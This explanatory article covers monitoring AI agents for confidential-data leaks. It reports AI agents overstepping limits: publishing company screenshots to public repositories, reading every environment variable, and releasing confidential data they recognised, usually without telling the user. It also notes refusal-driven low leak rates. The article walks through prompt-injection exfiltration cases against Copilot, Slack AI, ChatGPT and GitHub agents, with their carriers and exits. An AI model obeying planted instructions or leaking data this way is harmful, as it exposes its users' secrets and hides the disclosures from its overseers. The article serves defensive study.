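# Monitoring AI agents' tool calls for leaks of confidential data

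## What does it mean for an agent's tool call to leak data?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, picking a tool, reading what the tool returns, and acting again until it has an answer. Companies connect agents to their email, contracts and customer records, and to tools that reach the outside world. An agent with both kinds of access can send private data to someone who should not have it. A tool call leaks data when it gives a recipient information they have no right to, and nobody with the authority to release that information has agreed.

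Taint tracking is the established way to catch leaks in ordinary software. It marks private data when it enters a program, copies the mark to everything the program computes from it, and checks the marks wherever data can leave. The copying step is hard with a language model, because any word of its output may depend on any word of its input. Information flow control keeps the marks outside the model and treats its whole output as marked. Data loss prevention (DLP) inspects outgoing messages for sensitive material. A third approach is to try to detect, from the model's internal computations, whether it is about to send out a secret.

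### The agent loop

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing assistant has three tools: one reads contracts from the company's files, one fetches web pages, and one emails suppliers. One contract contains the company's secret price ceiling of 4.2 million euros for a batch of pump housings. An employee asks the assistant to find suppliers for the batch and request quotes from the suitable ones.

The application that runs the agent puts this request into the model's context window, the text the model can read at one time, along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that contains the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a file name for the contract reader or an address and a message for the email tool. The model doesn't run any tools itself, as Anthropic's *How tool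 use works* explains. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces the next call.

The assistant's first call might open the contract, which adds its text, including the ceiling, to the context. Its next call fetches a supplier's product page, and that text is added too. When the assistant then writes an email, the model can draw on the employee's request, the secret ceiling, and whatever a stranger put on the web page. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that the application turns all of this into a single string of text each time round the loop.

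When a company's application runs a tool itself, it can refuse the model's request before the tool runs, which makes the tool call a natural place to check for leaks. But Anthropic offers to run some tools, including web fetching, on its own servers, and the customer's application then usually sees the call only after it has happened.

### Sources, sinks and the boundary

A source is a tool or store from which private or untrusted data enters the agent's context. The contract reader is a source of private data and the web fetcher is a source of untrusted data. A sink is a tool or channel through which data can leave or take effect, and the email tool is the obvious one here. (Usage varies. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), "source" means only a way for an attacker to influence the system.)

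A tool meant only for reading can still leak data. To fetch a web page, a tool sends an address to somebody else's server, and the address can include text from the agent's data, which whoever runs the server can then read. The web fetcher is therefore a sink as well as a source. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "retrieval" tools, which read, from "execution" tools, which act. Guarding only the tools that act would miss leaks like this one.

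You can't tell from a tool's name whether a call crosses the organisational boundary, which separates people inside the company from everyone else. The same email tool can send a message to a colleague in the legal department or to a stranger, so a check that looked only at the tool would have to block both messages or allow both. To distinguish them, you have to look at the recipient, which is one of the call's arguments. Costa and colleagues treat an email's recipients, or the participants in a group chat, as the readers of the channel, and check whether all of them are allowed to read what the message contains.

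Even a recipient inside the company may not be entitled to see everything. Researchers often describe this with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives the information and on the norms under which it was first shared. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 125 simulated office tasks, each of which mixed facts the recipient needed with facts the recipient should not get. The nine models tested, all since superseded, disclosed at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. Agents generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, and more in reports to superiors than in messages to staff. So the models distinguished somewhat between insiders and outsiders, but they were worse at matching a particular fact to a particular role. One of the failures that Fu and colleagues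 mention is disclosing a walk-away price during a negotiation, the same problem the manufacturer faces.

### Attacks and mistakes

Suppose a supplier adds a line to its product page, addressed to AI assistants, that asks for the buyer's maximum budget "so that we can prepare a suitable offer". If a purchasing assistant complies, this is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in content it reads, against its user's wishes. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes the weakness in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) to the shared context, because everything in it reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (the word pieces that a model processes) and models cannot reliably tell whose instructions should count.

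Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. The purchasing assistant has all three. Without the contract reader, there is nothing to steal; without web pages and other outside text, the attacker has no way in; and without any outward channel, the ceiling cannot leak. In *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, Willison judges that outward communication is generally the easiest of the three to remove, but a purchasing assistant needs it to write to suppliers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

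Security researchers have extracted data this way from many commercial products, though current models resist most attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. A later model, Anthropic's Opus 5, did better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time. Even low success rates are a risk because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, which is why Willison calls even 99% protection a failing grade in security.

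An agent can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists as a separate risk that a model may send an outside tool more than the user expected. The purchasing assistant might tell a supplier the budget ceiling because including it in a request for a quote seems helpful.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) measured how often 15 agents leaked data in this way on 117 everyday requests. In one, a user wants to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list, and the agent includes personal items from the same list. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios in which other models leaked, so the figures are useful for ranking agents but are a poor measure of how often leaks happen in an ordinary office. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7%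 of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Both included the information the task required in more than 80% of scenarios, so Claude's lower leak rate was not just the result of refusing to work.

The lethal trifecta describes how an attacker steals data, but an accidental leak requires only two of its three parts, private data and a way to send it out. Even if the manufacturer blocked every web page and incoming email, the assistant could still disclose the ceiling unprompted. Meta likewise warns that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

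### Three ways out for one number

The assistant can leak the ceiling in three ways, whether through an attack or by accident. It can copy the figure into an email ("our limit is 4.2 million euros"). It can reword it ("we have a little over four million"). Or it can reveal the ceiling through its choice of which suppliers to write to, without mentioning money.

Copying and rewording are both explicit flows, in which private content passes into the output. Rewording is harder to catch, since a search for "4.2 million" will not find "a little over four million". Even a language model that is given the secret misses some disclosures. Fu and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents' messages used particular sensitive facts, and compared its judgments with the majority view of three people. They differed in 43 cases, and in 38 of those the majority saw a disclosure that the model had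 missed.

The choice of supplier can leak the ceiling in a different way. Suppose three suppliers publish their prices: Adler asks 3.9 million, Brandt 4.1 million and Corvo 4.6 million. The assistant requests quotes only from suppliers whose prices are within the ceiling, so it emails Adler and Brandt but not Corvo. Anyone who knows this rule and sees who received an email can conclude that the ceiling is at least 4.1 million and below 4.6 million. This is an implicit flow: the assistant's action depends on the secret, but the secret appears nowhere in the text. Even a close reading of both emails would not reveal the leak.

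With $n$ different known prices, the pattern of emails shows only which of $n+1$ ranges contains the ceiling, so it leaks at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or two bits for three suppliers. A single supplier usually learns less. If Brandt receives an email, it learns only that the ceiling is at least 4.1 million. The limit rises with the number of suppliers, and repeated purchases under the same ceiling would narrow the range further.

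The same problem arises with negotiating agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, test agents that represent one party against another, and illustrate the failures with the sale of a used car whose owner has a secret minimum of $12,000. The agent can state the minimum in conversation, write it into a listing, or remark that the seller "seems pretty motivated", which weakens the seller's position without giving a figure. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an AI seller faces several buyers with hidden budgets, and a buyer's opening offer could expose a large budget straight away. The researchers prevented this by drawing every opening offer from between 25% and 30% of the list price, whatever the buyer's budget. This works because the offer no longer depends on the secret budget, but it also means the buyer can't use the budget to choose an opening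 offer. The equivalent for the purchasing assistant would be to write to Corvo too.

### Labels, hidden states and probes

A confidentiality label on data records who may read it, and an integrity label records who may have written it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, their labels combine too. In the scheme Costa and colleagues use, only people who may read both pieces may read the result, and anyone who may have written either piece counts as a possible author. Suppose the purchasing and legal departments may read the contract, and the purchasing department and Brandt may read a delivery schedule. Then only the purchasing department may read a summary of the two, and emailing it to Brandt fails the check. The label does not depend on the wording, so "a little over four million" carries the same restriction as the exact figure.

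Hidden states, also called activations, are the model's intermediate results. For each token, at each of its layers, a model computes a vector, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from cases where they already know the right answer. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, add up the results, and squash the total into a score between 0 and 1:

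$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the squashing function. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) take the hidden state at the last token before the agent's reply, so a score is available before the agent acts. The score adds little computation because the model computes the hidden state anyway.

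To turn a probe's scores into alarms, someone has to set a threshold. Suppose a probe scores nine tool calls. The four that leak score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and the five harmless ones score 0.75, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four leaks and flags one of the five harmless calls, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls that it flags, is 20%. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags no harmless calls but catches only two leaks. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks calls without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random leak scores above a random harmless call. The leak scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

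The false-positive rate matters a lot because leaks are rare. If an agent makes 100,000 tool calls a day and 100 of them leak, a monitor that catches every leak with a false-positive rate of 1% still raises 999 false alarms, about ten for each real one. Kale and Vishwanath assume that every alarm goes to a slower and more expensive second check, so they judge a probe by how many second checks it triggers as well as how many attacks it misses.

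A high AUROC also doesn't show what the probe has learned to detect. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, argue that a probe that separates attacked from clean runs almost perfectly may not be recognising malicious content, because the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. Even a probe that did recognise planted instructions would miss the leak if the purchasing assistant read only the company's own contract and told Brandt the ceiling to be helpful, because that run contains no planted instructions.

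## How have agents let private data out in practice?

Most known leaks are demonstrations by security researchers, who attack a product, report the flaw to the vendor, and publish once the vendor has fixed it. By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 of these disclosures, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and noted that vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data had taken. Such a list is a poor guide to how often agents leak data, because researchers, many of whom sell security products, publish the attacks that work, and a company whose data leaked this way might never notice.

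Planted text does exist outside the laboratory, though. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as part of its anti-abuse measures, and now says it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing injection tools aimed at agents.

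### Links and images

A chat assistant can leak data without calling any outward tool. The application may display part of the assistant's text answer as a link or an image, and a browser has to request an image from a server to show it. If the purchasing assistant's answer contained an image whose address ended in "4.2-million", the employee's browser would send the price ceiling to whoever ran the server.

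An early case involved Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's chat messages. Kale and Vishwanath recount that in August 2024, a message in a public channel made it leak content from private channels through a link, which the user still had to click. Slack patched the flaw.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software that can search a worker's emails, chats and files. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the case, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection against a product in use, meaning that the victim didn't have to click. The attacker sent the worker an email. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material and gave an answer that contained an image. The browser automatically fetched the image from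 a web address that contained the private data, as United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains.

Microsoft's defence against this was a content security policy, which tells a browser which servers a page may contact. Copilot's policy blocked unknown servers but allowed Microsoft's own Teams service, which the attack used to pass the request on. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, named the technique "LLM Scope Violation" and warned that other assistants that retrieve documents might also be vulnerable.

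A year later, Copilot could still leak private data through image requests. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that placed an instruction inside a link. When a worker clicked the link, Copilot followed the instruction, searched everything the worker could read, and put what it found into an outgoing image request. The attack could expose emails, meeting details, files and login codes. This time the trusted go-between was Bing, Microsoft's search engine. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to watch for unusual connections to Bing's image service. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and ThaiCERT found no reports of real attacks.

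The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato, found three more routes out of Copilot. Simonovich disclosed them on December 3 in *ReLeak* (2026). Each attack began with an unread email, and the data left through an image address, a saved-file link, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The image request again went through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The code sent data out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that was documented as blocking outgoing traffic. Microsoft closed the three routes between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

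*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Copilot's record supports them. Besides SearchLeak, Varonis had found Reprompt, a flaw in the personal version of Copilot that Microsoft learned of in August 2025 and patched in January 2026, as The Next Web reports. Varonis also found CoSnitch, another Copilot leak, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covered in August 2026. Microsoft patched all of these flaws, but researchers kept finding new ways to make Copilot follow a stranger's instructions and new ways to get the data out.

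ChatGPT has also been vulnerable to leaks through displayed content. Its optional Lockdown Mode restricts contact with outside systems so that planted text has fewer ways to steal data. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how crafted content got past those restrictions through ChatGPT's web page previews and could steal a user's chats. OpenAI has patched the preview feature.

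### Pull requests and public comments

Coding agents usually have tools that can publish text, so an attacker doesn't need to hide anything in an image. Many of these agents work on GitHub, where companies keep code in private or public repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on most public repositories. Issues there are public, and so are pull requests, in which developers propose changes to the code.

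In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a public GitHub issue could make an agent disclose private data. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* explains that the user had connected an assistant such as Claude Desktop to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The user asked the assistant to look at the issues in a public repository. Text planted in one issue led it to open a public pull request that listed the user's private repositories by name. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that this single connection supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

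Opening pull requests is one of the connection's purposes, so blocking them isn't a workable way to prevent this leak. BeyondMachines advises users to be extremely cautious when they ask an agent to review public issues, which leaves the user to spot an attack that the agent missed.

GitHub later built its own agent feature, Agentic Workflows, in which an agent reads issues and acts on a repository according to instructions written in ordinary text. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs published GitLost, an attack on one such workflow. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The attack used text planted in a public issue to make the agent read a private repository and paste its contents into a public comment.

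*GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* notes that both repositories belonged to the same organisation. A check based only on whether the organisation owned the destination would therefore have allowed the comment. To catch the leak, the check would have had to consider who could read the destination, since anyone can read a public repository.

Reports differ on whose fault GitLost was. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* relays Noma's view that no change to the code can fix it, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a badly configured workflow. Both can be right, because a company can stop this leak by making private repositories off-limits to any workflow that strangers can trigger, but the agent would still follow a stranger's instructions with its remaining access.

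### Leaks without an attacker

In the largest documented leak by agents, which involved no planted text, coding agents published more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub. Researchers at Glow Labs reported the problem in September 2026 and named it PixelLeak. The images came from 343 companies (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*) and included customer billing records and screenshots of unreleased features.

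*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) traces the leaks to code review. Developers asked their agents to prove that a user interface change worked, and the agents took screenshots for reviewers. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request only in the browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put the screenshots in a public repository, where reviewers and anyone else could see them. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created such a repository in the developer's personal account and posted a utility company's billing records there. The agent ran on the employee's laptop, outside the company's GitHub organisation, and the security team didn't notice.

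The practice of uploading screenshots also spread. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a free tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At some large companies, the agents had found the tool themselves. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable set of instructions within a week, and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

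Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5 on a copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent couldn't attach images from the private repository, reasoned that they had to be hosted elsewhere, and created a public repository for them. Opus 5 resisted every attack in the 129 browser scenarios, so resistance to planted instructions evidently doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. This was a single run on a toy project, so it can't show how often the mistake happens.

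PixelLeak is the strongest evidence here of real exposure, because the images belonged to real companies and were publicly available online. It does not show how often agents leak data, because Glow Labs could find only public images and the number of screenshots that agents handled safely is unknown. Anyone could download the exposed images, but strangers may not have done so.

Passwords can be exposed even before an agent publishes anything. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding agent that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords, and leaked live ones. An agent has a reason to look for a missing setting, but reading every variable brings secrets into the context that the task doesn't need. The application then sends them to the model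 with the rest of the conversation, so if another company runs the model, the secrets have already left the organization.

Dragos, an industrial security company, tested whether AI services keep prompts private. Between July and November 2026, it sent roughly two million prompts to widely used services. Each contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials that would alert Dragos if anyone used them. Strangers visited the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos found evidence that providers had been broken into and that companies on marketplaces for running models were reading customers' prompts without permission. A check on the agent's tool calls would miss these leaks because the data leaves in the request to the model.

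The most detailed test of accidental disclosure comes from Cyberhaven, which sells data security. It asked agents to write and publish a routine marketing report on six months of product performance. The agents could read the internal documents they needed, along with board papers and customer data marked as confidential. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that five models leaked confidential information in 87 of 100 runs. Three models with openly available weights leaked in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two in 30 of 40. The agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway.

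Asking the user for permission did little to prevent these leaks. Cyberhaven programmed a simulated user to tell the agents to use their own judgment whenever they asked for approval, so the test couldn't show what a careful human would have refused. But even a careful human couldn't have refused most of these leaks, because in 69 of the 87 the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the user, and in 54 cases it published before the user had answered.

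The 87% figure may not be a general leak rate, because every run used the same simulated company and task. Software classified the outcomes, and people checked 29 of the runs, agreeing with the classification in 26. All 29 had leaked, so the check is little evidence of how well the software recognised runs without a leak. Cyberhaven (2026) also launched a security product for agents in the month the results appeared, though it didn't include the product in the test. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* can show more about how leaks vary with the work, because its agents do several jobs, including handling refunds, analysing sales and publishing a blog.

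An agent can also have a low leak rate because it did less work. In Goel and Gurevych's tests of everyday requests, GPT-5.4 leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time, according to UKP Lab, which ran the tests.

### Comparing the exits

The table leaves out the password case and Dragos's test, where the exposure could begin with the request to the model. "Tool call" means a call that publishes or sends data and that the application could inspect before running.

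| Case | Planted text | Exit | Tool call? | What left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (2024) | Message in a public channel | Link shown to the user | No | Content from private channels |
| GitHub MCP (2025) | Public issue | Public pull request | Yes | Names of private repositories |
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email | Image in the answer | No | Data that Copilot could read |
| SearchLeak (2026) | Link the user clicked | Image request | No | Emails, login codes, files |
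| GitLost (2026) | Public issue | Public comment | Yes | Contents of a private repository |
| ChatGPT preview (2026) | Crafted content | Displayed web page | No | Chats |
| ReLeak (2026) | Unread email | Image, saved-file link or code | Code only | Confidential data from emails |
| PixelLeak (2026) | None | Public repository | Yes | Screenshots |
| Cyberhaven's test (2026) | None | Published report | Yes | Whole files and extracted facts |

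How data leaked depended on what each product could do. Attackers who targeted chat assistants mostly used links, images and previews, while coding and publishing agents leaked data through their work tools. A company that checked every tool call of a chat assistant would have missed most of the attacks on Slack AI, Copilot and ChatGPT. To catch them, it would also have to treat the displayed answer as a route by which data can leave, and either inspect the addresses in it or refuse to load outside images. A list of trusted servers is not enough if one of them forwards requests to other servers, as Teams and Bing did.

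A check based on confidentiality labels has a similar gap if it treats the employee as the only recipient of the answer. Suppose the purchasing assistant shows the employee an answer that includes the price ceiling. The check passes because the employee is allowed to read the contract. But if the answer also contains an image whose address includes the ceiling, loading the image sends the ceiling to the image's server, so the check has to treat that server as a recipient too.

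Being able to inspect a tool call also doesn't help if nobody inspects it. In PixelLeak, the agents created repositories with commands that a monitor could have read, but at the manufacturer the commands ran on a laptop and went to a personal account. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames.

In the attacks on products, the agents mostly copied the private text rather than rewording it. That should help a filter that searches outgoing text for known secrets, although the filter would first have to decode any encoded text in a web address. The accidental leaks are harder for such a filter to catch. PixelLeak's billing records were pictures, which a text search can't read. In Cyberhaven's test, the three open-weight models published entire files in only 16 of the 57 runs in which they leaked data, and some of the other leaks were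 facts that the agent had worked into a new report.

A perfect detector of planted instructions would have stopped all seven attacks, whatever the exit, but not PixelLeak or the leaks in Cyberhaven's test.

None of these cases is an implicit flow, in which the agent's choice of action leaks the data. This is only weak evidence that implicit flows are rare. An attacker who can copy a whole document has no reason to extract it one choice at a time, and researchers who search public servers for private text or screenshots won't find a leak that contains neither. For example, they would find nothing online if the purchasing assistant leaked information by emailing Adler and Brandt but not Corvo.

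## What does information flow control guarantee in ordinary programs?

An ordinary program's actions can depend on a secret just as an agent's can. A script that emails only the suppliers whose prices are within the manufacturer's ceiling reveals as much about the ceiling as the purchasing assistant did. Since the 1970s, researchers in information flow control have developed methods to find such dependencies and stop secrets from reaching the wrong people. Their guarantees differ because they track different dependencies.

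### Labels that form a lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) introduced the standard model of information flow control. In it, every place that can hold information, such as a variable or a file, has a label. A relation called "may flow to" determines where information with a given label can go, and an operation called the join combines the labels of two pieces of data to give the label of anything computed from them.

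When labels list permitted readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C may read $x$, and B, C and D may read $y$:

$$\{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

Sending the sum $x+y$ to A could reveal something about $y$, which A is not allowed to read. When labels list the permitted readers of each piece of data, data may flow to a place only if everyone who can read that place is on the data's list.

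Denning argued that the join has to be exactly this strict. The result needs at least the restrictions on $x$, because a program could set $y$ to zero, making the sum a copy of $x$. It needs no restrictions beyond those on $x$ and $y$, because any place allowed to receive both values could combine them itself. Mathematicians call such a join a least upper bound. A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

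The "may flow to" relation must also be transitive, meaning that if $x$ may flow to $y$ and $y$ may flow to $z$, then $x$ may flow to $z$. Otherwise, a program could make a forbidden copy in two permitted steps. Transitivity makes checking much easier because a sequence is secure if every step in it is secure.

The examples that follow need only two labels, secret and public. Public data may flow anywhere, but secret data may flow only to places labeled secret.

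### Noninterference

The labels determine which flows are allowed, but a guarantee also needs a definition of what it means for no information to flow. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced one called noninterference. Suppose some users of a system work with secrets and others have no clearance. The system satisfies noninterference if deleting every command the cleared users gave would not change the output the uncleared users see.

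For a single program, the equivalent requirement is that changing the secret inputs changes nothing that an outsider can observe. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two starting states of the program's memory, and write $m_1 =_L m_2$ if they agree on all public variables. A program $c$ satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

$$m_1 =_L m_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{out}(c, m_1) = \mathrm{out}(c, m_2)$$

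where $\mathrm{out}$ is the program's public output.

The supplier script fails this test because it emails Adler and Brandt when the ceiling is 4.2 million euros, and emails Corvo as well when the ceiling is 4.7 million. One such pair of ceilings is enough to prove a leak. But a pair that produces the same output, such as 4.2 and 4.3 million, doesn't prove that the script is safe, because the condition has to hold for every pair.

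### A leak through a skipped assignment

Denning defined an explicit flow as one caused by an assignment or an output, and an implicit flow as one caused by a test that decides whether such a command runs. The implicit flow occurs even if the program skips the command. Suppose $b$ starts at 1 and the program runs the line "if $a = 0$ then $b := 0$". If $b$ is still 1 afterwards, you know that $a$ was not 0.

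A taint tracker can catch many implicit flows by tracking tests as well as data. Whenever the program runs an assignment that depends on a test of secret data, the tracker marks the assigned variable as secret. Denning used an example from J. S. Fenton to show that this still misses some flows. In the version below, $x$ is secret and the other variables start out public.

```
y := true
z := true
if x then y := false
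if y then z := false
output z
```

| Line | When x is true | When x is false |
|---|---|---|
| `if x then y := false` | y becomes false and secret | The program skips the assignment, so y stays true and public |
| `if y then z := false` | The program skips the assignment, so z stays true and public | z becomes false and stays public, because y is public |
| `output z` | true | false |

The output equals $x$ in both runs, but the tracker labels it public both times. When $x$ is false, the program does not change $y$, and the unchanged value reveals $x$. The tracker changes labels only when an assignment runs, so $y$ keeps its public label.

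Developers still make this mistake. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found it in CaMeL, a recent system that tracks labels through code written by a language model.

### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to check the program before it runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a compiler that does this if the programmer declares a label for every variable. When the compiler reaches a test, it checks that the labels allow the tested data to flow to every variable that the program could assign as a result. Fenton's program passes only if the labels allow $x$ to flow to $y$ and $y$ to $z$. If $x$ is secret and $z$ is public, no label for $y$ meets both conditions, so the compiler rejects the program.

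The compiler also rejects some safe programs. Denning and Denning showed that no procedure can identify exactly the programs that leak. To judge the line "if $f(x)$ halts then $y := 0$", such a procedure would have to determine whether an arbitrary computation halts, which is impossible. Their compiler therefore checks every flow written in the code, including flows that can never happen. Suppose $z$ may not flow to $y$, and the program contains the line "if $x = 0$ then if $x \neq 0$ then $y := z$". No value of $x$ passes both tests, so $z$ is never copied to $y$, but the compiler still rejects the program.

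Shared procedures cause a similar problem. A sorting routine has to accept secret lists, so its programmer would have to declare its input secret, and its output would then be labeled secret even when the list was public. Denning and Denning solved this by working out the output's label separately for each call, which is safe if the output depends only on the inputs and public constants.

Other repairs let the program run under stricter rules. Denning proposed that the compiler add an instruction after each test to raise the label of any variable that a skipped assignment could have changed. In Fenton's program, $y$ and $z$ then become secret whatever the value of $x$, so the tracker can block the output in both runs. The compiler has to know everything that the skipped code might have done, however, and *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is hard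 in languages such as JavaScript.

Fenton, and separately Gat and Saal, proposed undoing the assignment instead. If a variable's label rises during a test, the machine restores its old value and label afterwards. In the example, $y$ always goes back to true, so $z$ always becomes false and the output no longer depends on $x$. This stops the leak, but the program no longer behaves as written.

A machine can also give each variable a fixed label and block any forbidden assignment while the program runs. But blocking assignments can leak secrets. Denning warned that a program could deliberately attempt a forbidden operation whenever a secret had a certain value, and somebody could then learn the secret from the log of aborted operations. If the machine skips forbidden operations without recording them, the code is harder to debug.

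The simplest rule ignores the program's structure and treats everything a program writes as if it depended on everything the program can read. Denning and Denning list several early systems that worked this way. The rule is easy to implement and covers both explicit and implicit flows. But if a program can read even one secret file, the rule prevents it from writing anything public, even when the file has no bearing on the output. This is an extreme case of label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until a program can do almost nothing useful.

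### Why one run is not enough

Some security rules are easy to check by watching a program run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule by stopping the program when it tries to make such a write. Noninterference, by contrast, compares runs, so whether one run is acceptable depends on what the program would have done with a different secret.

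Suppose you change the fourth line of Fenton's program so that it sets an unused variable $w$, instead of $z$, to false. The new program always outputs true, so it leaks nothing. But when $x$ is true, both programs take the same steps: they set $y$ to false, skip the next assignment and output true. A monitor that sees only those steps can't tell the leaking program from the safe one.

Schneider's general argument in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is that a monitor that observes only a program's steps lacks the information to predict how else the program might have run. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result by saying that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite point in a single run.

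A monitor can still prevent every leak if it also blocks some harmless runs. For example, it could block all public output once the program has read a secret. It can block fewer harmless runs if it has information about the code that didn't run, as in Denning's repair. But it can't separate leaking programs from harmless ones exactly by watching only one run.

### Settling for explicit flows

Most practical taint trackers ignore implicit flows. Schoepe and colleagues asked what such a tracker does guarantee, and called the answer explicit secrecy.

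To check a run for explicit secrecy, you list the assignments and outputs that the program carried out, in order, and leave out the branch conditions. You can replay this fixed list of commands from any starting memory. Let $f(m)$ be the output of replaying the list from memory $m$. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if $f(m_1) = f(m_2)$ whenever $m_1$ and $m_2$ agree on all public variables. This condition resembles noninterference, except that every replay runs the same commands, whatever the secret is.

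Fenton's program passes this test. When $x$ is true, the list sets $y$ and $z$ to true, then sets $y$ to false and outputs $z$, so every replay outputs true. When $x$ is false, every replay outputs false. Neither list depends on $x$, but the choice between them reveals $x$ completely.

Some programs satisfy noninterference but fail explicit secrecy, so explicit secrecy is not simply a weaker form of noninterference. Schoepe and colleagues give the example "if $h = 0$ then output $h$, else output 0", where $h$ is secret. The program always outputs 0, so it leaks nothing. But when $h$ is 0, the recorded command is "output $h$", and replaying it with another value of $h$ gives a different output.

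They also proved that any run a basic taint tracker doesn't stop satisfies explicit secrecy. The tracker is a little stricter than necessary, since it would stop a program from outputting $h - h$, which is always zero.

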